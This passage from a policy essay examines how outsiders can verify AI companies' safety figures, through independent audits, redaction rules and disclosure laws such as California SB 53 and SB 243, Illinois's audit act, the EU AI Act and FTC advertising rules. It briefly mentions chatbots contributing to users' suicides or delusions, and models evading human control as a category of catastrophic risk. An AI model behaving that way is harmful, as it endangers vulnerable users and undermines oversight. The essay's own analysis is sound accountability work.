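A central fund would keep a provider's income from depending on its findings. At $600,000 each, Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for a basic audit, 20 audits a year would cost a modest $12 million. Companies could pay in proportion to their revenue, but if payment is voluntary they can threaten to stop, so the fund would need several years of money in advance. It would not help evaluators whose main worry is losing access.

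Having a third body assign the provider would address that worry more directly, because a company couldn't punish an evaluator by choosing another one next time. Random assignment is unrealistic while so few organisations can do the work. Instead, the body might choose among providers with the right expertise, and the company could object only on stated grounds such as security or a conflict of interest. The body could also send a second provider to repeat a random sample of the work. Gujarat's auditors knew that somebody might check their readings, but AI evaluators currently have little reason to expect this.

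The easiest remedy is to give assurance providers the right to say that a company has redacted something, which METR, Apollo and Transluce already have. This stops a company from hiding that evidence exists, which removes one of the main excuses for silence. The right's value depends on how much detail the provider can give. Readers learn almost nothing from "OpenAI removed some information", but they would know which conclusion to doubt if the provider wrote "OpenAI removed the error rate on which our second conclusion depends".

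Allowing redactions still lets the company decide what to keep secret. A columnist for Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when disclosure could enable harm. The public report would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. Brundage and colleagues suggested an arbitrator for the same purpose. Under OpenAI's current terms, Transluce can take a dispute to executives and then to the board's safety committee. The committee is some distance from the product teams but is still part of the organisation the report is about.

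An outside judge could have checked whether each piece of evidence Anthropic removed would help a competitor go faster. Where it would, the judge might have allowed a range in place of an exact figure. A judge would also take pressure off the evaluators. METR and Redwood had to weigh every argument with OpenAI against the chance that companies would stop inviting outsiders in. If a judge had decided what to cut, the evaluators could have written the report they thought was right, and OpenAI would have taken its objections to the judge.

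## What does the law make companies publish, show to officials or prove?

AI companies agree to outside evaluation by contract and can refuse to sign the next one if they dislike the terms, but they can't refuse a legal requirement. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written disclosure rules for AI companies, but most of these rules cover catastrophes such as a chemical attack. A claim such as "harmful replies fell by 70%" comes mainly under newer laws on companion chatbots and much older advertising rules.

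| Law | Who sees the evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, on the most powerful models | The public sees summaries, and state officials see a little more | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, on the same models | Much the same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, on the same models | An outside auditor sees the full evidence, and the public sees a redacted report | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
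| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | A state office receives yearly figures and posts them online | In force; first figures due from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law"), on children and companion chatbots | An outside auditor, with summaries for the attorney general and the public | Signed in September 2026; most duties start in July 2027 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Rules for AI auditors and their audits | Signed in September 2026 |
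| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

The state laws could still change. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

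### What the public can read

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it sets the thresholds at which a model might be dangerous. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can include these summaries in a system card.

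The act therefore requires part of the metric definition and some version of the metric value. It doesn't require graders' error rates, margins of error or example test items, and it only encourages developers to follow industry best practice. A developer's report could comply with the act while meeting few of the criteria in STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the act wouldn't require its developer to report on the risk. Its duties also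 don't cover OpenAI's figures on psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance.

A developer may redact a required document only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Dangerous test questions would qualify under public safety, and a privacy law could justify removing personal details. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity is not a permitted reason. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and it must keep the full version for five years.

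This rule has a gap, because the act requires only summaries. A developer has to explain why it blacked out a test score, but not why it left the score out of its summary altogether. Lawmakers could close the gap by listing the figures a summary must contain.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer that announced a 70% fall in dangerous answers about nerve agents could break this rule if it knew the fall came from a change in its grader. The rule would not cover the same announcement about bad medical advice.

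New York's RAISE Act will probably give readers little information that they can't already get from the Californian documents. Davis Polk says the act will require developers to file disclosures, publish their risk-management documents and report safety incidents. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 after negotiating changes with the legislature, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

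Those changes brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and cut its maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million. California's cap is $1 million per violation. For any company above the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the penalty alone is a weak reason to publish bad news.

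### What a count of crisis referrals can show

California's SB 243 is the state law that comes closest to requiring figures on everyday harm. It covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, but not those that businesses use only for tasks such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online.

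The count of notices won't show how many people are in distress. If each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate for suicidal planning or intent received one notice a week, the company would report about 62 million notices a year. It would report the same total if 62 million people received one notice each.

Readers will also need to know how many people use each chatbot. A company with 900 million users and two million notices would have issued about two per 1,000 users, while one with a million users and 50,000 notices would have issued 50 per 1,000. Judged by the number of notices alone, the second company would look much safer. SB 243 allows the report to include "only the information listed", which doesn't include the number of users. A company could still publish its user numbers elsewhere, as OpenAI does.

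Year-on-year comparisons could also mislead readers. A company that gets better at detecting suicidal messages will issue more notices even if no more users are in distress, and a company whose detector breaks will issue fewer, which will look like an improvement. SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which may discourage them from using the worst detectors, but it doesn't require them to report how many cases their detectors miss.

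An earlier version of the bill would have given readers better evidence. The July 2025 version required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The second figure would have measured the product's behaviour, which the final law's figures do not. The July version also required regular outside audits. TechNet and other trade groups objected that reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose AI without much benefit to users. A later analysis for the Legislature shows that the count of referrals replaced the two original counts, and the final law does not require audits.

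The trade groups had a point about the cost to small operators. But a company that counts its referral notices already has to detect the messages that trigger them, so also counting those detections should add little expense. Counting how often the chatbot brings up suicide before the user does would take more work, because someone would have to build and check another grader.

### What only officials see

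Officials can read material that a company has good reason not to publish. The European Union relies on disclosure to officials more than the American states do. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include the most powerful ones. A provider can show it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

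Under that chapter, a company must send the AI Office, part of the Commission, a full report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and give its evaluation results. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

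An official can see from five samples what a test looks like, but can learn little about the failure rate. If a model fails on 8% of a test's items, five random samples have a 66% chance of containing no failures. The right to ask for more samples is therefore more important for checking a company's figures.

The public gets much less. Companies that follow the code publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company can therefore satisfy the code without publishing any metric definitions.

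The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, so it has a much stronger reason to cooperate than under the American state laws.

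The main risks covered by the code are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider other large-scale risks, such as those to public health. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in many users might qualify, but a company could argue that the harm was too limited to be systemic. The Commission's new powers therefore don't guarantee that it will check a figure like OpenAI's 0.07%.

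California officials also receive some information that the public doesn't. Under SB 53, a large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. They are useful because outsiders can't test an unreleased model, but they are the company's own summaries rather than the full assessments.

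### What an outside auditor sees

Illinois is the first state to make the largest AI developers hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The yearly audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act has an equivalent requirement.

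The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions sensibly protect a model's secrets, but a ban on copying would make it hard to recalculate a figure from millions of replies.

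The audit mainly checks compliance, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak framework. But the auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the section of the act that requires the audit, and that section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the audit covers that ban, the auditor would have to compare the company's public claims with its private evidence. Nobody will know until the first audits whether auditors and the attorney general read the act this way.

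The act forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the findings. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as industrial plants in Gujarat did under the system that hid most pollution violations. It is unclear whether a consulting firm that earns money by selling an AI company's products would count as having a financial interest in that company.

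Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The report has to describe the auditor's method, the information it reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. If auditors do this thoroughly, readers will learn more about them than they have about most AI evaluators so far. The act doesn't require the report to state the auditor's fee or explain why the company chose that auditor.

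The company decides what to redact, on the same grounds as in California, and the act doesn't provide an arbitrator. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests, so its drafters may have expected officials to obtain the full report sometimes. But officials have no clear right to it, so the auditor could be the only outsider who knows what the company removed.

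Illinois requires developers to provide the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could make it easier for independent researchers to compare many companies' reports. It won't help with figures that companies leave out or define differently.

### Audits of chatbots that children use

California's Adam's Law applies outside audits to more common harms. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT and whose parents sued OpenAI. OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day Governor Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

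The law covers physical harm, severe psychological harm and some other harms that a chatbot might cause a child. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess these risks and summarise the results of its evaluations. The operator must cite the public benchmarks it consulted and describe any evaluations that don't rely on public benchmarks, under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests.

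This is a reasonable way to deal with contamination. An operator can keep its test items private as long as it records what the test measures and how, and it must give a reason if it relies on a public test that its model may have memorised. But the law requires the operator only to document the assessment, not to publish it. The public gets only a "child safety policy" with a high-level description of how the chatbot prevents harm.

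The first independent audits are due by January 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that is later, and then every two years. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that operators must send the attorney general an audit summary and publish a high-level version. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032. The attorney general can request the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury.

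An operator also has to pay for a new audit before any substantial modification that its own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children. This deals with audits that are out of date by the time anyone reads them. It also gives the operator a reason to conclude that a change would not increase that risk, since it then avoids paying for an audit.

Two other Californian laws concern auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, while SB 813 sets up a framework for auditing whether AI systems comply with state law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state couldn't expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A public registry could make it easier to find a qualified auditor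 and to notice when a company keeps using the same one. Companies can still choose their own auditors under both laws.

At the federal level, the companies have only made voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it is weaker than the Illinois act even though it covers companies across the country.

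### A federal test with unpublished rules

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but Axios reported in August 2026 that the White House would not release the updated version. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the public won't learn the evaluation criteria, which companies the evaluations cover, which "trusted partners" get early access to models, or the reasons behind the results.

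Londoño accepts that some details should stay secret because they could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack. A list of the attacks that succeeded against a model would be one example. He argues that officials could withhold those details and still publish the definition of a "covered model" and the evaluation criteria.

His argument fits the distinction between test items and metric definitions. Some criteria could still be sensitive, for example if they revealed which weaknesses in American networks most worried the government. That would justify redacting only those criteria. Under SB 53, a company that redacts part of its own framework must describe what it removed and justify removing it.

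Londoño also fears that secrecy will make every result look political. Critics may suspect that a company won approval through friends in the White House, while its supporters may suspect that a grudge was behind any objection. He gives no evidence that either has happened, but an honest official couldn't easily disprove the accusation while the criteria are secret.

He also asks whether a company could still be held liable for a false safety claim after its model had passed the government's test. A secret test would be poor evidence in the company's defence, because outsiders could not tell whether the government had examined the claim.

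### Proof of advertised claims

American consumer law covers a much wider range of safety claims than the frontier AI laws do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making the claim. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. A company that says tests prove its claim must have those tests.

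Under the FTC's rule, unlike SB 53's ban on false statements, a company can break the law by announcing a figure without adequate evidence, even if the figure later turns out to be right. The FTC can demand the company's evidence and show that it was inadequate, without having to work out the true rate of harmful replies.

Texas used its own consumer-protection law in a case about an AI error rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of serious factual errors, of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and said in September 2024 that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented the rate accurately. It settled without paying a penalty.

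Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 random summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. If they checked 10,000 and found none, the true rate could plausibly be 30 times the advertised one. The rate also depends on what the company counts as "severe", which a hospital couldn't tell from the number.

Under the five-year settlement, Pieces can advertise such a metric only if it discloses what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or if it hires an independent auditor and keeps its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. An AI company could do either to support a claim that harmful replies fell by 70%, without publishing any conversations. But the settlement binds only Pieces, and because no court ruled on the case, it doesn't establish that other companies must do the same.

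The FTC's case against Workado concerned an accuracy figure measured on the wrong kind of text. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify academic writing, although Workado promoted the tool for more general use. In independent testing on general-purpose text, the tool was right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The FTC's final order in August 2025 prohibits Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence.

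A safety figure can have the same problem. If a company tests its chatbot on 1,000 prompts written by staff and then advertises that harmful replies to users fell by 70%, it needs a reason to think the prompts represent what users ask. OpenAI avoided part of this problem in October 2025 by reporting its live-traffic results separately. A regulator could still ask whether OpenAI's graders were equally accurate before and after the update.

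The company could answer that question in private. The rule requires it to have evidence, but doesn't give customers or researchers a right to see it. Consumers can't sue under the federal act, and a California appeals court held in 2003 that private plaintiffs can't make a company substantiate its advertising under the state's consumer laws. Those plaintiffs have to prove the claim is false or misleading, which is very difficult when only the company has the data. Public officials can demand the evidence, but they have to choose which of thousands of claims to investigate.

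A company might also argue that a system card or a research post isn't advertising. That argument would be weaker if its sales staff sent the document to customers or if its home page repeated the figure. Statements in a technical paper that few customers read would be harder for the FTC to challenge, because it treats a claim as deceptive only if the claim is likely to affect customers' decisions.

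The rule also applies only to claims specific enough to test. "Harmful replies fell by 70%" needs evidence, while "our most thoughtful model yet" is probably too vague to need any. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to remove the number, even though the number gives outsiders more to question. Leaving out a fact can be deceptive if it makes a published claim misleading, as when a company advertises a large fall in one kind of harm but hides that the same measure rose a month later. But if a company makes no claim about how often its chatbot harms people, this rule generally doesn't require it to measure or publish the rate.
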